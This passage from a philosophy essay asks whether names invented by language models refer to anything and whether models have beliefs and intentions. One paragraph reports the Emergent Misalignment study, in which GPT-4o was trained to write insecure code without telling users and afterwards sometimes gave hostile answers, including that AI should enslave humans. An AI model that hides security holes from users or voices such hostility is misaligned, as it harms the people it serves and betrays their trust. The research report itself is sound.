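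Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes a more recent version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view. It requires a model's internal states to carry information about the world and to have a history of selection for doing so. Such a history can cover new cases, just as a honeybee's dance can indicate a flower patch that no bee has danced about before. Feedback training might therefore explain new names in models that have had it. The objection then depends on how well models without feedback training do at the naming task, and Lederman and Mahowald did not test this.

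The intentions of the model's makers might also give an invented name its meaning. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading still stands for that temperature because the maker intended readings in general to work this way. Lederman and Mahowald object by imagining two teams that build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. If the makers' intentions supplied the meaning, only the second team's model would produce meaningful names, which seems odd to them.

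Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, defends the appeal to makers. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends automatic messages to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. He extends the idea to chatbots, which their designers built to give true answers. Wheeler could accept that the two teams' models differ, since he thinks a system's purpose makes its text true or false.

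But the bank and thermometer examples don't show how a maker's intention could determine what an invented name refers to. "Samuel" refers to Wheeler because he meant himself by it when he filled in a form, and a thermometer has a scale that assigns a temperature to every reading. No form or scale links "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre. Wheeler doesn't discuss invented names, and a general intention that a chatbot should say true things doesn't determine whom its new names refer to.

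The person who wrote the prompt may have intended whatever name came back to refer to the person the text best described. To rule out that intention as the reason the name refers to Robespierre, Lederman and Mahowald imagine feeding a model random prompts, perhaps from a program that draws single words, until one happens to match the original prompt. They judge that the resulting name would still refer to Robespierre, though nobody intended anything by the prompt.

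This judgement is hard to rely on because, by their own account, a string of randomly drawn words has no meaning as a whole, so the model would be answering a meaningless request that nobody made. The Korean experiment isn't a better case. Nobody asked the agents for a new word, but the researchers had described the concept to them and had a definite view of what a new word should stand for.

Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate. On a simple version of this view, marks mean whatever a reader would take them to mean, but then a sentence the wind forms in the sand means as much as one a person writes there. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever developed a better version, on which we should assign the meanings that would give an interpreter the most knowledge. This version gives the wind's marks no meaning, because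 they are too random to give anyone knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain" to English speakers. Someone could learn about the weather from it, but the croak is not an English word and doesn't mean rain in the way the word does.

The frog is a good counterexample to the view as they present it. But a bibliotechnist could exclude both the frog and the wind by adding that readers can settle the meaning of a new name only when it appears in text that has already inherited meaning from people. Nearly every word around "Marion Starlight" has a history of human use, whereas the croak resembles an English word by coincidence.

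### Coining without intentions

Some philosophers, including Jessica Pepp of Uppsala University, deny that a name needs someone's intention behind each use in order to refer. Her paper *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of description theories of reference. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she distinguishes meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language itself. On her view, people's words have both kinds, while a model's words have only the second. That second kind can explain how a model's use of "Shakespeare" refers, but not its use of "Marion Starlight", because that name has no established meaning in English.

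Grindrod uses the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers use the name by relying on that information, as everyone alive now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are only ever consumers. But someone who has never dealt with a thing directly can still start a naming practice for it, as a historian today could by giving Robespierre a new nickname. The picture is a harder case for Grindrod because the model made the triangle and has it in the text it is processing, so it deals with the triangle about as directly as it can deal with anything.

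In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) give the fullest account of how words could begin without intentions. They accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but argue that meaningful language doesn't require such intentions, even in people.

Stone and Stojnić begin with slips of the tongue. When people speak, a concept activates a network of stored words, the activation spreads to related words, and the speaker says the most active one. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" may therefore say "tennis bat". They have used the word "bat", although they didn't intend to. Someone who says "rats belong to the cat family" when they meant "cats" has said something false. So intentions determine neither which word someone produces nor what it means. For Stone and Stojnić, two people use the same word if the items they selected trace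 back to the same coining. Language models also seem to select words in a suitable way, since they represent the different senses of a word like "bat" differently.

Kripke's example of someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon" seemed to show that the owner's intentions matter to what the name refers to. Stone and Stojnić say that the owner has made a new word with an old spelling, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. On their account, what a new word refers to depends on the circumstances that prompted it and on conventions for interpreting sentences that introduce words. In their model, those conventions pair a new name with a prominent thing in the situation. For example, "bromance" referred from its first use to a real kind of friendship, whatever its inventor thought such friendships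 were like.

Stone and Stojnić apply this to both of Lederman and Mahowald's examples by replacing the model with a friend. In the first, the friend describes Marion Starlight in much the same words as GPT-4, but has misremembered some history and is thinking of Paul Barras, who helped to overthrow Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić hold that the text is still about Robespierre. In the second, the friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. Stone and Stojnić say that Ted is still the rooster.

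The Barras case is less convincing than they suggest. If the friend later explained that Marion Starlight was Barras, we would naturally object, "But Barras wasn't executed!" That objection assumes the friend said something false about Barras, which supports Kripke. Their shortened description also leaves out the paranoia and the Committee, so it fits Saint-Just about as well as Robespierre. The drawing example works better because the friend says which animal gets which name. In the Barras case, the friend never says who is to be called Marion Starlight, and uses the name as if it already belonged to someone.

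Stone and Stojnić count Lederman and Mahowald among the theorists who radically revise our understanding of language, and they present their own view as an alternative. That description fits only part of Lederman and Mahowald's paper, which says that its account of inherited meaning requires no revision of standard theories. Lederman and Mahowald argue that invented names force anyone who denies that models have attitudes either to change the theory of meaning significantly or to deny that the names mean anything. Stone and Stojnić also attribute to them the conclusion that "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to, but Lederman and Mahowald say only that such cases provide some evidence of intentions. Since Stone and Stojnić reject Kripke's requirement, they are offering the kind of new theory that Lederman and Mahowald said was needed.

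### Could the naming sentence be enough?

The cockerel and the frog suggest another reply, which neither pair of authors makes. Suppose a model prints "I will call the triangle at the top Zorp". Every word except the last has a long history of human use, and on Lederman and Mahowald's account the arrangement of the words can inherit meaning too, so the sentence specifies what "Zorp" will stand for. Kripke allowed descriptions to fix what a name refers to, so perhaps "the triangle at the top" fixes what "Zorp" refers to without any intention on the model's part.

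If a machine prints "Let p be the largest prime below 100", the later line "p is 97" seems true, and "p is 89" would seem false. It would be strange to withhold these verdicts until we knew whether the machine had intentions. An obvious objection is that naming is something people do, and a sentence can be meaningful without anyone naming anything. J. L. Austin imagined someone who walks up to a new ship, smashes a bottle on it and announces a name of their own choosing. The words make sense, but the ship doesn't get the name. That is because the person has no authority to name ships, whereas nobody needs authority to introduce a label for use in the next few lines.

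The reply does require bibliotechnists to loosen their idea of derivative meaning, because "Zorp" would depend on human meaning without copying any human word. In the January 2024 preprint, Lederman and Mahowald worried that a system that generates new instances of reference is no longer only passing on existing knowledge. But they already accept that a model can print a meaningful sentence that nobody has written or thought before, such as "Plato was born in 1564", so allowing it to print a definition is a fairly small further step.

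The harder problem is that the words "the triangle at the top" don't determine which picture is meant. Copying gives the phrase only its standing meaning, so something else has to connect it to this picture. Stone and Stojnić's conventions about prominence could make that connection, because the picture is in the conversation. If they are right about those conventions, the reply handles the example that Lederman and Mahowald considered more difficult.

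The GPT-4 text that Lederman and Mahowald quote contains no sentence that introduces the name "Marion Starlight", so Saint-Just remains a possible referent alongside Robespierre. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If one of them first wrote that it would call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the new name could get its reference from the old one, which would rule out Saint-Just.

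### Perhaps the names don't refer

Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a simpler answer, that most model text inherits its meaning but invented names refer to nothing. This answer keeps bibliotechnism simple and, unlike Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, does not imply that all model text is meaningless. The drawback, according to Lederman and Mahowald, is that accepting it means denying that some apparently meaningful text is meaningful.

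We seem to lose little by treating "Marion Starlight" as only a placeholder. The user can play the game by reading the text as clues about somebody, and the clues work equally well if the name refers to no one. If it is a placeholder, that would also explain why it is so hard to say whether the name refers to Robespierre or Saint-Just.

It is harder to accept that the name doesn't refer in the picture case, where "Zorp is above the square" looks plainly true or false. Even there, the name may soon come to refer. If the user replies "Make Zorp bigger", a person has used the name to mean the triangle. The preprint counts the prompt as part of the human text from which a model's words can inherit meaning, so the next time the model prints "Zorp", it has a human use to copy. Only the model's uses before the user's reply would fail to refer.

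Two agents that talk only to each other might agree on a word for an unfamiliar object and use it to find the object again. A bibliotechnist who holds that an invented name refers only if a person takes it up would have to say that this word never referred to the object.

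## Whether models have beliefs and intentions

If models have intentions, the names they invent need no special theory. "Zorp" would refer to the triangle because the model intended it to, which is also how a person's new nickname refers. How much this solves depends on what counts as an intention, and Lederman and Mahowald rely on a fairly undemanding standard.

### When an explanation is good enough

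That answer comes from interpretationism, on which whether a system has attitudes depends on how well they explain its behaviour. An early source is Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which discusses systems whose behaviour can at least sometimes be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone can predict its moves from its program, so an opponent does better to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett added that this didn't mean the computer really had beliefs. Interpretationists in Lederman and Mahowald's sense would say that it did, provided the explanation was good enough.

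Lederman and Mahowald use three criteria for a good explanation:

- Accuracy: its predictions are mostly right.
- Power: it makes predictions in many different circumstances, which we can specify independently.
- Tractability: its predictions are easy to work out.

An explanation has to do well enough on accuracy, power and tractability taken together, and how well may depend on what other explanations are available. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is tractable, but it has no power, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" does much better. It gives us reason to expect that she won't want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow. An explanation from atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody can use atomic physics to predict whether a friend will want coffee.

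People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone might chat for an hour with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and conclude that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say this person would be mistaken, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table also predicts its blunders. An explanation that appeals to beliefs doesn't have to fit every bit of behaviour, though. Shivering and slips of the tongue don't show that people lack beliefs.

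If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for a list of Lu's features, it might reply that Lu is human, does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's training and internal numbers explain this reply, but nobody could use them to predict it. We can predict it much more easily by supposing that the model believes what we told it and also has general beliefs about professors of French history. We can even predict some errors this way. If the model makes up a job for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

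Comparing the belief explanation only with one based on the model's internal numbers is too easy a test. Another explanation is that the model continues a text as a well-informed person would. This predicts the office hours and the Cambridge address just as easily, and it attributes beliefs only to an imagined writer. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) prefers an explanation like this, in which models simulate whatever text is plausible in context. He points out that prompting a model to play a villain instantly reverses its apparent beliefs. To choose between the two explanations, we need to know what stays the same when the model's role changes.

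### How much do invented names add?

Some illustrative numbers show how the argument from names to attitudes works. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that models have attitudes, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then become convinced that names like "Zorp" refer. They consider this 90% likely if models have attitudes and 45% likely if they don't, since some new theory of naming might be true. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of these likelihoods gives the new odds:

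1/4 × 0.90/0.45 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 equal a probability of one third. Lederman and Mahowald give no figures and claim only that the names should raise our confidence.

The result depends heavily on the 45%. Someone convinced by Stone and Stojnić's theory that words can begin without intentions might raise it to 80%. The probability of attitudes would then rise only from 20% to 22%.

We observe only the text a model prints, not whether the names in it refer. People introduce names all the time, so a program trained on human writing would probably print such text with or without attitudes. If the text is 90% likely from a model with attitudes and 85% likely from one without them, seeing it raises the probability of attitudes only from 20% to 21%. Most of the original increase came from being certain that the names refer. With the original numbers, someone who is only 70% sure of this after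 seeing the text should put the probability of attitudes at about 25%. That much doubt seems reasonable for "Marion Starlight".

The new names add the least evidence for interpretationists, who judge whether a model has beliefs and intentions by its behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists already have an independent case for such states, based on models' partial success at solving maths problems, keeping track of things in a story and reasoning about social situations. Inventing a label and using it consistently is one more such success, and anyone who has watched a model name variables in a computer program would expect it. Whether the label refers to anything is not further behaviour, so it gives interpretationists no additional evidence.

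Reference matters more to someone who accepts Kripke's account of naming but rejects interpretationism. For them, if "Zorp" refers, the model must have intended it to. But if they are confident that a model can't intend anything, they will conclude that "Zorp" doesn't refer.

### A claim that became narrower

The published paper ties the evidence closely to interpretationism. The January 2024 preprint made stronger claims. It said that under interpretationism the names were "strong, straightforward evidence" of attitudes, and that many other views would also count them as evidence, including some kinds of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. It concluded that there was some evidence of "at least a limited form of agency" in models.

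The published version drops the claim about functionalism and now describes the names as "some evidence" of attitudes as interpretationists understand them. Lederman and Mahowald add that such attitudes don't require consciousness, intelligence or any special internal state. They note that fish have beliefs on many theories, though few people fear that fish are superintelligent. They are sceptical of views that ascribe consciousness to models.

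The definition of interpretationism also changed. In the preprint, a system had attitudes if the hypothesis that it had them, together with the assumption that it was rational, gave the *best* explanation of its behaviour. In the published version, the explanation only has to be a good one. This makes it easier to attribute beliefs to a system even when there is a more accurate account of its internal workings, but it also leaves more room to argue about how good the explanation must be.

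The broader claim has some support. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review theories of belief and desire, from undemanding ones to ones that require particular internal structures, and find that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have both. But a language agent is a model inside a larger program that gives it memory and lets it plan and act, and this difference matters on several of the theories. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were true. This account is easier to apply to a program that books flights than to one that lists facts about Lu.

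### Beliefs, quasi-beliefs and full agency

In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers estimated a less than 10% chance that the models of the time were conscious. One of his reasons was that they seemed to lack unified agency. They could take on many personas and often appeared to have no stable goals or beliefs beyond predicting text. This worry also applies to whether models have beliefs and intentions, though Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that models are conscious.

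More recently, Chalmers described chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In passages that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says that most philosophers don't think the right kind of behaviour is enough for belief, so he uses the interpretationist's definition of belief to define "quasi-belief" instead. We can then say that a model quasi-believes Lu teaches French history, and predict what it will print, without settling whether it believes anything. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them.

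This lets bibliotechnists use the explanation while still denying that models have real attitudes. If the vacuum cleaner labeled part of its map "Room 3", the label would seem to stand for that room, and we could explain why without crediting the machine with a real intention. If a quasi-intention is enough to introduce a label, the fact that "Zorp" refers is not evidence that the model has anything more than a quasi-intention. Bibliotechnists would still have to revise Kripke's account of naming, but the revision would be fairly small.

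Chalmers also asks which thing has the quasi-beliefs. A chatbot's replies in one conversation may come from several different machines, and the same model holds many conversations at once. His answer is what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far. This suits invented names, because "Zorp" may stand for a triangle in one conversation and a dragon in another. If anything intended the name to refer to the triangle, it was the thread, not the whole model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, ask instead about the characters that models simulate. They discuss Jonathan Birch's view that these characters exist only in the user's imagination. Birch supports this view by pointing out that several models may help to produce a single character. This is less of a problem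 for an interpretationist, because what matters on that view is whether the resulting behaviour forms a consistent pattern.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models have internal representations according to the main theories of representation, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have robust dispositions to act. A model might therefore represent Lu as a historian without having the goals that would make this a belief in the ordinary sense.

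Cappelen and Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that advanced models are full cognitive agents. They begin with everyday descriptions, such as "ChatGPT answered my question", and argue that these are literally true. Answering suggests knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action suggests intention. Like Lederman and Mahowald, they leave consciousness aside. Their argument depends heavily on taking the everyday descriptions literally. People also say that a satnav told them to turn left, and few would infer that it knew the way. Cappelen and Dever argue against treating such descriptions of models as loose talk, but someone who doubts that models have beliefs will probably also doubt that they answer questions in the sense that requires knowledge.

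### What researchers find inside

Lederman and Mahowald predicted that advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would not undermine the interpretationist case. They compared interpretability methods to neuroscience and said that the methods did not produce explanations nearly as easy to use as those that refer to beliefs.

Some newer explanations of model behavior are quite easy to use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already had internal activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The explanation "It planned to end on 'rabbit'" is short and correctly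 predicts what such an intervention will do. However, the researchers said their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This explanation is about a plan, so it supports talk of beliefs and intentions more than it competes with it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants interpretability researchers to aim for such explanations. He proposes "thought logging", a running list of a system's goals and judgements. An entry for a chess program might record that it aims to win and is 80% confident that a certain queen move will do it. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that its internal activity encoded which pieces were on which squares. When they altered that activity to change the colour of a piece, the network's moves suited the altered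 board better than the real one.

Other experiments he describes are less favourable. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not reply with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions. If gaps like this were common, the hypothesis that models have beliefs would do worse on accuracy.

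So interpretability could undermine the case for attitudes, as the ELIZA example shows. Knowing how ELIZA works explains its replies better than attributing beliefs to it does. If researchers found that a model's answers about Lu came from a few shallow word associations that also predicted its mistakes, interpretationists should change their minds about those answers. Pointing out that the model learned by predicting text wouldn't be enough. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from how a model was trained that predicting text is all it does. They also warn that success on a task is weak evidence of ability if small changes in wording make the model fail.

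Internal evidence may not be enough by itself either. One method is to look for an internal state that does just what beliefs, desires or intentions do, and label it accordingly. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that "ecological worries" cast doubt on this method in standard cases. As the title suggests, researchers would still have to study how models behave.

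### Does belief talk work across situations?

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without telling the user about them. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

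Explaining the model's behavior by its beliefs and desires does well here on explanatory power. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but writing it suggested bad intentions only in the first, and those intentions would show up elsewhere. The explanation is less accurate, since most answers were still normal. The rival explanation also fits, because a model that had learned to imitate a malicious person's writing might behave the same way.

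Preferences that persist when a model changes roles would be better evidence that it has attitudes of its own. Congdon accepts that some exist, such as the support for animal welfare found across Claude models, but thinks they are rare. Frankish holds that a chatbot's only basic desire is to play the chat game. This can explain why its other preferences change so easily, since a chatbot asked to play a villain plays the game well by sounding like one. But we can predict little from this desire until we know what a good move would be, and to work that out we again have to ask what a person in the role would say.

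Lederman and Mahowald, with Siyuan Song and Jennifer Hu, propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They had models reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. The models could appear to meet a weaker definition of introspection while failing to meet this one. If the same is true of intentions, GPT-4's report that it meant Robespierre by "Marion Starlight" would be no better evidence than a careful reader's guess.

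### New knowledge without a knower?

Bibliotechnism claims that models have no attitudes and that they only transmit information that already existed. Gopnik has since restated her own view with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), which compares models with markets and bureaucracies as well as with print and libraries. The comparison with markets makes the view more flexible, because a technology such as a market can produce new information without being an agent. A market price draws on what many buyers and sellers know, but possibly none of them knew the price beforehand.

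Results in mathematics show why that flexibility matters. In *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes short programs and an ordinary program scores them. The model then receives the best ones as examples to improve on. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the largest known before. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and supplied the outline that the model filled in. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues described a later system that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer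 than a well-known method from 1969 needs. People again had to supply the means of scoring each attempt.

Nobody knew these results before, so the systems did more than pass on existing knowledge. A bibliotechnist could reply that the results already followed from what mathematicians knew. But that standard would also rule out every discovery by human mathematicians, since all theorems follow from their axioms.

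Producing new information doesn't show that a model has beliefs or intentions, since a pocket calculator does the same when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. An interpretationist would care more about how the system reached its result. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produced many candidates and built on the ones that scored well, which explains their progress without mentioning beliefs. The case for attributing attitudes is stronger for a model that works through a problem by itself. If it abandons one approach after several failures, proves a simpler case and then returns to the original problem, the easiest way to predict those steps may be to suppose that it wants a proof and has come to think that its first approach won't work.

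Saying that the model is only continuing a text as a skilled mathematician would does not make its next step easier to predict. If the result is new, no mathematician knows how the text should continue, so we would have to ask what someone who wanted the proof, and had seen the earlier attempts fail, would try next. This is the same reasoning about beliefs and desires, applied to an imaginary mathematician instead of the model.
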